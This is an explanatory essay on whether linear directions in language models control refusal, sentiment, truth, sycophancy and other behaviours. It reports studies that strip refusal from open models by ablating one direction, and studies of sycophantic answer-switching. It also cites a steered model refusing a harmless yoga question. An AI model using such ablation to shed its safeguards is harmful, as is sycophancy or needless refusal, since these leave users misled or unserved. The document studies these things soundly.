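# Whether control by a few linear directions distinguishes safety behaviour from capabilities and other concepts in language models

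## What does it mean to say that one direction controls a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers make a chat model by training it further to follow instructions and decline to help with harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in each of thirteen open chat models, refusal depended largely on one direction in the model's internal activations. Deleting that direction barely changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Some readers concluded more broadly that safety training is shallow while a model's capabilities are robust.

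"One direction controls a behaviour" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence. Whether the lesson follows depends on which meaning applies.

### Activations and directions

A language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, layers pass information to one another through an activation vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can store different information in different parts of the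 space. That information stays there until a later layer removes it.

A direction is a unit vector *r* in that space. The component of an activation *x* along *r* is the dot product *r*·*x*, a single number found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that models encode high-level concepts, at least approximately, as directions or small subspaces. Researchers interpret the hypothesis differently, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

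As a toy example, suppose a model's residual stream has only two dimensions, and its average activation is (4, 5) on positive reviews and (1, 1) on negative ones. The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the sentiment direction, *r* = (0.6, 0.8).

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in the activations. Here it can compute *r*·*x* and compare the result with a threshold. A positive film review at (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and a negative review at (2, 1) scores 2. The class averages score 6.4 and 1.4, so a threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, classifies both reviews correctly.

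Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 5*r*, which is (3, 4), to the negative review's activations changes them from (2, 1) to (5, 5), the same as the positive review's. So every later layer receives the same input as it would for the positive review.

Directional ablation removes the component along the direction:

*x*′ = *x* − *r*(*r*·*x*)

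For the positive review, *r*·*x* is 7, so the edit subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the negative review, it subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two reviews are now identical, so every later layer treats them the same way. A restaurant review at (1, 3) has a component of 3 along *r*, so the edit subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is far from the other two. If the remaining axis carries the difference between films and restaurants, the edit preserves that difference.

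The edit has rank one, so it deletes a single number from each activation. That is one of two numbers in the toy model, but one of 2,304 in a small real model such as Google's Gemma 2-2B. Zero is also not always a neutral value. The average negative review scored 1.4, so setting every component to 0 moves all the reviews slightly past the negative average. An ablation can therefore work partly by pushing activations towards one side.

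### Sentiment in real models

Real models come fairly close to this picture. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models with at most 2.8 billion parameters (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). They filled a film-review template with positive or negative words and extracted the direction in five ways. In the first layer of GPT2-small, the difference in means and the weights of a trained probe pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular). Random directions had a similarity below 0.03 with all five.

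The direction also affected what the models wrote. The team gave them a glowing film review to continue and added increasingly negative multiples of the direction. The continuations became steadily more negative while staying broadly coherent. In an ablation test, the team took real one-sentence reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and deleted the direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost about three quarters of its above-chance performance. Deleting random directions changed performance by less than 1%.

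That result is strong, but the ablated direction came from a search that optimises directly for effect on the output. When Tigges and colleagues swapped sentiment values between paired real reviews in Pythia-1.4b, swapping along the optimised direction flipped 54% of the verdicts, while swapping along the difference in means flipped only 17%. They wondered whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or just the main axis of several related ones.

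### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A concept can be *read* linearly if a linear probe predicts it on fresh examples more accurately than always guessing the more common class would. This evidence is easy to get, but it shows very little about behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, an older model that predicts words from their context. A probe could tell from the activations whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common class. When the team removed everything their probes could find about phrase beginnings, word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%, so the part of the network after the edit made no use of that information. Across the six grammatical and naming properties they tested, a probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much removing the property reduced word-prediction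 accuracy.

*Mediation* is a stronger claim, that ablating a direction or small subspace largely removes the behaviour and adding it produces the behaviour. Showing this requires an intervention and also a control, because any edit may damage the model. The usual control is to apply the same edit to an equal number of random directions.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of the BERT work and shows how much the conclusion depends on a comparison with random deletions. The original method trains a probe, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats until probes fail. In this replication, removing fine-grained parts of speech took 765 projections and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 15%. Because 765 random projections cut it even further, to 5%, this drop can't show that BERT needs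 parts of speech to predict words. A method based on class means needed only 45 projections and reduced accuracy to 65%, while 45 random projections left it at 94%. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a concept, gave a similar contrast. These two results show that BERT does depend on part-of-speech information to predict words.

Even with good controls, the direction that detects a concept best may steer it poorly. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous series of directions in three chat models, from a probe that corrects for how the examples of each class spread out to the plain difference in means. They compared steering at an equal side effect, measured as the shift in the model's next-word predictions on neutral text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best detector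 was not the best steering direction. The gap was large for truthfulness, where the best detector moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, but some direction in between steered better than either. That advantage shrank or vanished when the probe and steering texts matched.

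*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers the explanation that probes pick up whatever predicts the label, including patterns along directions that barely affect the output. Restricting probes to directions with a large downstream effect improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma, and lowered detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) also found that the best direction for detection was not the best for steering, in this case with conflicting instructions such as JSON against plain text. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 on the behavioural measure and caused refusals and repetition, while steering with an average of four separate probes scored 0.530.

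Whether a direction controls a behaviour depends on the behaviour as well as the method. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Alomana, tested Gemma 2-2B with questions about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, yet steering along the difference in means made the model fabricate more answers and refuse less often. For output format, however, one direction both distinguished plain JSON from JSON wrapped in code markers and, when added, removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect. The format test used only 32 easy arithmetic queries on one small model, so it shows that the same direction can detect and control a behaviour, but not how often this happens.

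An edit can also change behaviour through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how. Suppose one direction correlates with a concept but has no effect on the output, while another could affect the output but is normally inactive. An edit along a mixture of the two uses the concept information in the first to activate the second. The behaviour changes as the experimenter hoped, but further evidence is needed to show that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use.

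Finally, the claim that a behaviour can be removed *without other loss* needs its own evidence, because a direction that mediates the behaviour might also carry something useful. That evidence has to come from testing other abilities before and after the edit, and it covers only the abilities tested. A small shift on neutral text is reassuring but not sufficient. Sadeghi and Becker warn that two edits with equal effects on neutral text may disrupt particular tasks unequally.

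This last claim is the one that bears on fragility. A behaviour is fragile when a small change that takes little effort removes it and leaves other abilities largely intact. A claim that a behaviour is fragile has to specify the kind of change, because editing activations or weights requires access to the model's internals, which someone typing into a chat window does not have.

### The refusal result of 2024

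Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Without edits, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusal, and a separate classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

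This is good evidence of mediation because it includes both removing and adding the direction, and the results hold across models of different sizes from different developers. Random single directions had almost no effect in the sentiment experiments, so deleting an arbitrary direction probably wouldn't produce the same effect.

But control was more complete in some models than in others. On a second set of 159 harmful behaviours, the edited Qwen models complied in 78% to 84% of cases. The edited Llama-2 70B complied in only 4.4% with its default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The Llama-2 figures depended heavily on that prompt.

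For the question of other losses, the team made an equivalent permanent edit and ran standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, ARC of school science questions, GSM8K of school mathematics problems in words, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The changes for the largest model of each family, in percentage points, were:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
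|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The changes in MMLU (−1.4 to +0.1 points) and GSM8K (−0.7 to +1.5) were small, but TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its subject matter, which includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, is close to what models refuse to discuss. That explanation is plausible, but the drop still makes "no other loss" slightly too strong a description of the result.

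They concluded that current safety fine-tuning is brittle, partly because the edit needed no further training and took less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

They acknowledge substantial limits. The result may not carry over to untested models, particularly larger or proprietary ones, and all thirteen models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. Their method for choosing the direction relied on heuristics, so they present the work as an existence proof. They consider each of their coherence measures flawed in some way. They also do not claim to know what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when someone edits it, and the underlying concept could be harm, danger, or something without a simple name. Later work has found that refusal has several components.

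### From one direction to shallow safety

The broad lesson compares two sorts of thing. Refusing is a disposition, something a model tends to do. Solving an equation is a capability, something it can do when it tries. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A few linear directions mediate safety behaviour.
2. A behaviour that a few linear directions mediate is fragile.
3. Capabilities do not depend on a few linear directions in this way.
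4. Therefore safety behaviour is more fragile than capabilities.

Arditi and colleagues give evidence for the opening premise, at least for refusal, which is only one part of safety behaviour. They also show one case, under edits to a model's internals, where mediation and fragility occur together. They do not argue that the two always go together or make a general claim that capabilities lack such directions.

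The argument also does not establish that capabilities are robust. Even if everything that a few directions mediate is fragile, and capabilities are not mediated in that way, capabilities could be fragile for some other reason. To conclude that they are robust, one must add the premise that linear mediation is the main source of fragility, or measure directly how hard capabilities are to remove.

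The flat MMLU and GSM8K scores show that mathematics and general knowledge do not depend on the refusal direction. The same is probably true of most directions, since deleting 45 random directions in the BERT experiments barely affected word prediction. The scores therefore do not measure whether a few other directions control these abilities. A comparable test for mathematics would search for the directions it depends on, with as much effort as went into finding the refusal direction, and delete them.

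A reader raised almost this point when the team posted a preview of the work on a public forum in April 2024. The reader asked whether the same recipe, using some instructions that induce a behaviour and some that do not, could prevent unfriendliness, hallucination or wrong answers in mathematics. A reply cited earlier successes in steering truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but did not address mathematics.

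## Which other concepts are represented linearly, and how far does each direction control behaviour?

Researchers have used the method that finds a refusal direction to find directions for many other concepts, including sentiment, truth, sycophancy, personality traits and the habit of asking a clarifying question instead of answering. Some of these directions appear in models that never had safety training. Having a controlling direction therefore does not distinguish safety behaviour from other behaviour, though the directions differ in how much they control.

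Most of the early results come from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Newer studies of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 confirm that the directions exist, but also find that some concepts that seemed to have a single direction have several.

### Sentiment

Tigges and colleagues needed very little data to find their sentiment direction. They derived one version by clustering 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives without labels. They then used the direction to classify the tokens in ordinary web text that had the most extreme values along it. These classifications matched GPT-4's 78% of the time, compared with 89% for a direction from a trained probe.

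The direction also responds to context. In "Don't doubt it", the value at "doubt" is negative in GPT2-small's first layers and becomes positive a few layers later. Across 27 examples of negation, between 78% and 100% of the values flipped, depending on the method used to extract the direction.

Control was much weaker on natural text than on templates. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping values along the difference in means flipped only 17% of verdicts on real reviews, but 82% on template reviews like those that supplied the direction. Random directions flipped 0.6% and 0%, respectively. The optimised search's success rate on real reviews fell from 54% with one direction to 49% with two and 39% with three. A plausible reason is that the search was trained on templates, so the extra directions let it overfit to them.

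The sentiment direction's effect also depends on token position. Deleting it only at commas removed 36% of Pythia-2.8b's above-chance accuracy, nearly half the loss from deleting it at every token. The model collects a clause's sentiment at the punctuation and reads it from there later.

For newer models, *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Di Palma and colleagues (2025), who decoded sentiment with linear classifiers across layers and sizes of Llama models. Their result is evidence that sentiment can be read linearly, but not that a linear direction controls behaviour. The 2026 paper holds the event in a text fixed and varies the polarity and usage of the sentiment to find out what a single shared direction misses.

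### Truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". To find where in the model to look, they gave the 13B model a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from a run where the city was Toronto. Replacements at three groups of positions pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. One group covered the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model has processed the whole claim. In the two larger models, the activations there separated true from false statements along their two main axes of variation.

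Marks and Tegmark then extracted truth directions in several ways and intervened with them, which made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference-in-means direction classified statements about as well as trained probes did and had more causal effect. They explain that if an unrelated feature's direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, a standard probe tilts away from the truth direction to cancel interference from that feature. The tilt helps classification but makes the probe less effective for intervening on the model, which fits what Sadeghi and Becker later measured.

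Negation was the hardest case for a single truth direction. In the 13B model, the axis that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the axis for their negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model might represent two features, truth and close association. These coincide in plain statements such as "Paris is in France" but are opposed in negated ones, because "Paris is not in France" is false even though "Paris" and "France" are closely associated.

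A toy version shows how this breaks a probe. Give each statement a truth value of 1 or −1 and an association value of 2 or −2:

| Statement | True? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) |

The difference in means for the first two statements is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2). A probe along (1, 2) gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 and classifies it as false. It gives "Paris is not in France" a score of +3 and classifies it as true. The probe is therefore right on both plain statements and wrong on both negated ones. When the training data includes all four statements, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0). The association values cancel, so the difference in means lies along the truth axis.

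Something close to this happens in real models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means every false statement ranks above every true one. Probes trained on the simplest facts were near perfect on such facts from the fourth layer on. On negated facts, they scored about 0 between the fourth and tenth layers and transferred well only in the middle layers.

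*Truth is Universal* (2024) found that two directions are enough to separate true statements from false ones, whether the statements are plain or negated. The same pattern appeared in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, and two directions were also enough for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German. Larger models seem to represent truth more consistently across types of statement. In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, but in the 70B model they separated in the same direction for both.

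*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether a linear direction represents truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. It used statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fiction, or as ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these kinds transferred well to the others, but barely beat chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user's. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So a general truth direction exists, but a probe trained on one kind of truth may miss it.

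The model has several linear directions for truth. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on data from every domain, deleted its direction, trained another, and repeated. Each of the first five mutually perpendicular directions classified truth well across all the domains. After deleting four of these general directions, they could still find others that worked in one domain but whose accuracy fell towards chance elsewhere.

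Steering activations along domain-specific directions raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones but, surprisingly, steering them along the general direction slightly lowered performance. The direction that can be used to detect truth across the widest range of domains may therefore play no part in producing true answers.

Training also moves these directions. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between the directions for ordinary truths and sycophantic lies may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, though the scores only show that the two changes occur together.

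Their work also contains a warning about comparing directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, counts every dimension equally. But the activations in their data effectively varied along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192, so thousands of nearly empty dimensions add noise to the comparison. Ying and colleagues instead weight each dimension by how much the data vary along it. For two probe directions *a* and *b* and a covariance matrix Σ, the similarity is

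cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / √((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Two directions can therefore look unrelated by ordinary cosine similarity and still function nearly the same way as probes.

### Sycophancy

Rimsky and colleagues had shown by 2024 that a difference in means can steer sycophancy, according to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper shows how much the result depends on where the model is edited and what counts as sycophancy.

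Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied one narrow form of sycophancy, in which the model answers a question correctly, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and two small models, Gemma-3 4B and Llama-3.2 3B. Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the challenge.

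They trained probes in three places: the residual stream, the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and the MLP layers (components that process each token separately). They then steered along each probe's direction, away from sycophancy. The sycophancy rates, in per cent, were:

| Condition | Gemma-3 4B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
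| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

A probe on Gemma's residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy, but steering along its direction did nothing useful. Only steering the attention heads gave real control, cutting the sycophancy rate by 6 points in Gemma and 27 in Llama. But a random direction in Llama's heads also cut the rate by 9 points, so about a third of the improvement there did not need a sycophancy direction.

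The effect was also smaller on other questions. With the settings that had worked best on TruthfulQA, Llama's rate on MMLU questions fell from 63.9% to 58.8%, a slightly smaller drop than the plain instruction produced. Gemma's rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU and barely changed on ARC.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) steered LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna along truth directions, which represent factually correct statements in the models' attention heads. When Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma along such a direction, it answered more questions correctly both before and after being challenged, but it was about as likely as without steering to abandon a correct answer. The truth and sycophancy directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 and shared about a third of their most important heads. Answering correctly and keeping a correct answer when challenged therefore seem to be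 partly separate in the model.

Vennemeyer and colleagues separated three behaviours: agreeing with a user's wrong claim (sycophantic agreement), agreeing with a correct claim, and praising the user. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that replies "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" shows both sycophantic agreement and praise. To rule out ignorance as the reason for agreeing with a wrong claim, they used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction in the residual stream.

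In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Low cosines alone would be weak evidence of separation, given what Ying and colleagues found about that measure, but steering supported it too. Steering along each direction strongly changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other two nearly unchanged, and the pattern held in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The untargeted behaviours serve as the control because they show that each edit is selective, which a random-direction control would not show.

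So a developer who deletes "the sycophancy direction" may stop a model from agreeing with false claims but leave its flattery in place. Researchers also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites a survey in which experts consistently recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours. The paper treats open praise and subtler validation as forms of one tendency to flatter that differ mainly in how explicit they are. This fits the Qwen result, which separates praise from agreement, but the paper has no steering result that shows whether praise and validation share a direction.

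### Personality traits

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the refusal study, uses the difference in means to find directions for character traits in the residual stream. Vennemeyer and colleagues credit it with automating the method so that developers can monitor and adjust sycophancy at scale. They add that it measures sycophancy in only one way, so its results may not apply to other forms.

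*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found linear representations of refusal and all five other traits they tested in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B: hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, sycophancy and truthfulness. In a 28-layer model, both probing and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer. Another group found that middle layers also worked best for liberal and conservative perspectives in three 7B models.

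Traits may also combine to produce other behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) hypothesises that there are three kinds of sycophancy, each a combination of traits from a standard personality inventory. One kind combines more flexibility and liveliness with less sincerity, so the model agrees in order to win approval. Another combines more gentleness, flexibility and dependence with less prudence, so the model agrees in order to avoid conflict. If these hypotheses are right, deleting the direction for one kind would not reliably stop the others.

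### Asking a question instead of answering

The best recent test of mediation outside refusal concerns models' habit of asking for clarification instead of answering. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models prompts that conflict mildly with the values developers usually train in, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise. On 100 of these prompts, Llama-3.3-70B asked for clarification 42 times, which the study calls a "derail". A panel of language models labelled the responses.

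Jalal-Kamali began by using a probe to predict derails from the activation just before the model wrote its first word. The probe was up to 87% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. But some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and a probe could detect that from any competent model's activations. To measure this effect, he ran the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that had not written any of the responses, and it reached 72%. Much of the probe's accuracy therefore reflects the prompts, and a smaller part is specific to the large model.

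The interventions give stronger evidence. Jalal-Kamali took the difference in means at layer 40 from half of the prompts and added multiples of it while the model answered the other half:

| Multiple added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails (%) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 86 |

The rate rose steadily from never to nearly always, and the text stayed fluent even at the extremes. Deleting the direction at all 80 layers reduced derails from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the experiment was repeated with the two halves swapped. Deleting a random direction left 19 derails in the first run and 23 in the second. The random deletion changed the wording of most answers, so it was strong enough to affect the output, but it had little or no effect on derails.

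The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests that they capture roughly the same thing. Still, between a fifth and two fifths of the derails remained, so the directions only partly mediate the behaviour. The evidence also covers only one behaviour in one model, on 100 prompts. The prompts touch on values that developers train in, so the habit of asking clarifying questions may not be completely independent of safety training, even though a clarifying question isn't a refusal. That makes it less useful as a contrast with refusal than a behaviour like output format would be.

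### How unevenly steering works

These results are only roughly comparable, because some edits delete a direction and others push along it. Deletion removed about three quarters of Pythia's above-chance accuracy on sentiment, and 57% and 78% of Llama's derails in the two halves of the experiment. Steering the attention heads removed 15% of Gemma's sycophantic switches and 52% of Llama's, without subtracting the effect of random directions. Refusal is at the high end of this range in some models, but directions control some other behaviours to a similar degree.

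Much of the variation in control comes from the inputs. The sentiment direction controlled behaviour far better on templates than on real reviews, and the sycophancy direction lost much of its effect on questions from other tests. This suggests that a direction partly encodes the examples used to find it. A developer who tests steering only on similar text will overestimate how well it works.

An average can also hide inputs on which an intervention has the opposite of its intended effect. In the first half of the derail experiment, deleting the direction stopped the model from asking for clarification on 14 prompts but made it start asking on two others. In the second half, it stopped the model from asking on 18 prompts and didn't make it start asking on any.

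Pushing harder along a direction gave more of the effect for derails, but not always for sycophancy. When Genadi and colleagues steered the residual stream and MLP layers, the sycophancy rate rose and fell erratically as they changed the strength. Steering four MLP layers of Llama at once reduced the accuracy of its first answers, before any challenge, from 51.8% to 41.5%, and steering several layers sometimes produced gibberish such as "Einstein, but Einstein". Steering attention heads had a smoother effect and caused little change in the accuracy of first answers.

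### Concepts that do not fit on one line

Models don't represent every feature they use as a direction, so the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B arrange the numbers they use in two-digit addition in a spiral, and Llama 3 70B does something similar with the periodic table.

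Deleting a single direction cannot fully erase the day of the week if the days are arranged in a circle, because a circle spans two dimensions. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Deleting the vertical component merges Thursday with Friday, Tuesday with Sunday, and Wednesday with Saturday. Deleting the horizontal component leaves all seven days distinct, because their vertical components all differ. Deleting both components moves every day to (0, 0), which erases the day completely.

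Lee and colleagues count the circle as a non-linear representation, but Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. They add that no pretrained large language model is known to use a truly non-linear representation as a causal variable. Their description is more useful for the argument about safety, because a circle rules out control by one direction but not by a small subspace.

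Facts about the world give a different kind of exception. To get from a country to its capital, one can try to find a single matrix *W* and offset *b* that turn the activation for any country into the activation for its capital:

*h*(capital) ≈ *W* *h*(country) + *b*

Hernandez and colleagues (2024) found that models represent the relation between countries and their capitals linearly, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives, even though the models had learned both well. The likely reason, which Merullo and colleagues (2025) found in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, is that linear relations tend to appear only when the pairs often occur together in the training data. It is unclear whether frequency is the cause or the only factor.

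This is an example of information that a model has without representing it in this linear form. But "linear" has a weaker meaning here than it does for refusal, because *W* is a full matrix and may use thousands of directions at once. Even where the formula works, deleting a few directions would not necessarily stop the model from naming capitals correctly.

### What a claim of linearity has to specify

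The weaker form of the hypothesis is that models represent *some* features as directions. This is hard to refute but nearly uninformative, since a defender can say that any counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues argue that the question "is the hypothesis true?" has no answer as it stands. A claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

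Each of the four can change whether a concept appears to be represented linearly. Statements about "larger" and "smaller" share a truth direction in Llama 2 70B but not in the 13B model. The truth probe that labels negated statements backwards in layer 4 labels them correctly in the middle layers. The dataset also mattered for word vectors, an older technique that solves analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" by vector addition. One set of vectors scored 75% on the original analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

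Whether a linear probe can read a concept from a model may depend mainly on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small GPT on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead trained probes for "my piece" and "your piece" on the same model, accuracy rose to 99%, because the model represents pieces relative to the player whose turn it is.

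In the survey's formal version, a feature is linearly represented at a given place if some matrix *W* and offset *b* predict it there with an average error no greater than a tolerance ε. In symbols, for inputs *x* from dataset *D*, with activation *h*(*x*), true value *y*(*x*) and an error measure ℓ:

average over *D* of ℓ(*W* *h*(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Whether a concept counts as linear depends heavily on the tolerance ε. With a large enough ε, even the black and white pieces in Othello would count, so a claim that a concept is linear needs to include the error rate.

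The formula covers only how a representation forms. Lee and colleagues treat whether the model uses that representation as a separate claim, which must be tested by intervention, as mediation must. Llama-3.3-70B forms a general truth direction but does not seem to use it.

### Do linear tools make everything look linear?

Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method and never test it. Geiger and colleagues similarly observe that causal research on arithmetic, factual recall, truth, sentiment and grammar all assumes that a linear transformation will reveal any relevant structure.

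Linear separations are also easy to find. Jalal-Kamali notes that a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly even if there is no signal. He therefore scored his probe on unseen prompts and repeated the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. Perpendicular directions are easy to find too, because even two random directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

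But this can't explain the steering and ablation results, because random directions had almost no effect for sentiment and derails. There are also independent reasons to expect training to produce some linearity. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false near false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, because this helped it predict what came next.

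The theory is less complete for large models. Mathematical work shows that the usual way of training language models encourages linear structure in the last layer, just before the model picks a word. But experiments repeatedly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild conditions, every network that solves a task can count as running every algorithm for that task if there is no limit on how its activations are translated. Allowing only linear maps keeps the claim that a network runs a particular algorithm from becoming trivial. There are also other reasons to favour linear maps. Later parts of a model can easily use information that is linearly available, and variables found with linear maps have helped researchers predict how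 models behave on new versions of a task. Geiger and colleagues nevertheless expect that some representations will require more complex, non-linear shapes.

The directions that researchers have found and tested against random ones are probably real. Nobody knows what share of a model's concepts have such directions, because a search with linear tools gives little evidence about the concepts it fails to find. In work on Othello, for example, an earlier team concluded that the board representation was non-linear, and a linear one was found only after the feature was redefined. Similarly, a failed search for a direction behind mathematical ability would not show that none exists.

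## What does linear concept erasure remove, and what does it leave behind?

Linear concept erasure starts from a set of labelled activations, so it needs no open-ended search for a direction. The label might be the gender of the person a biography describes. The method computes an edit to the activations after which no linear probe can learn to predict the label. A theorem specifies exactly which edits achieve this, and it applies to any label, including labels for safety behaviour and for capabilities.

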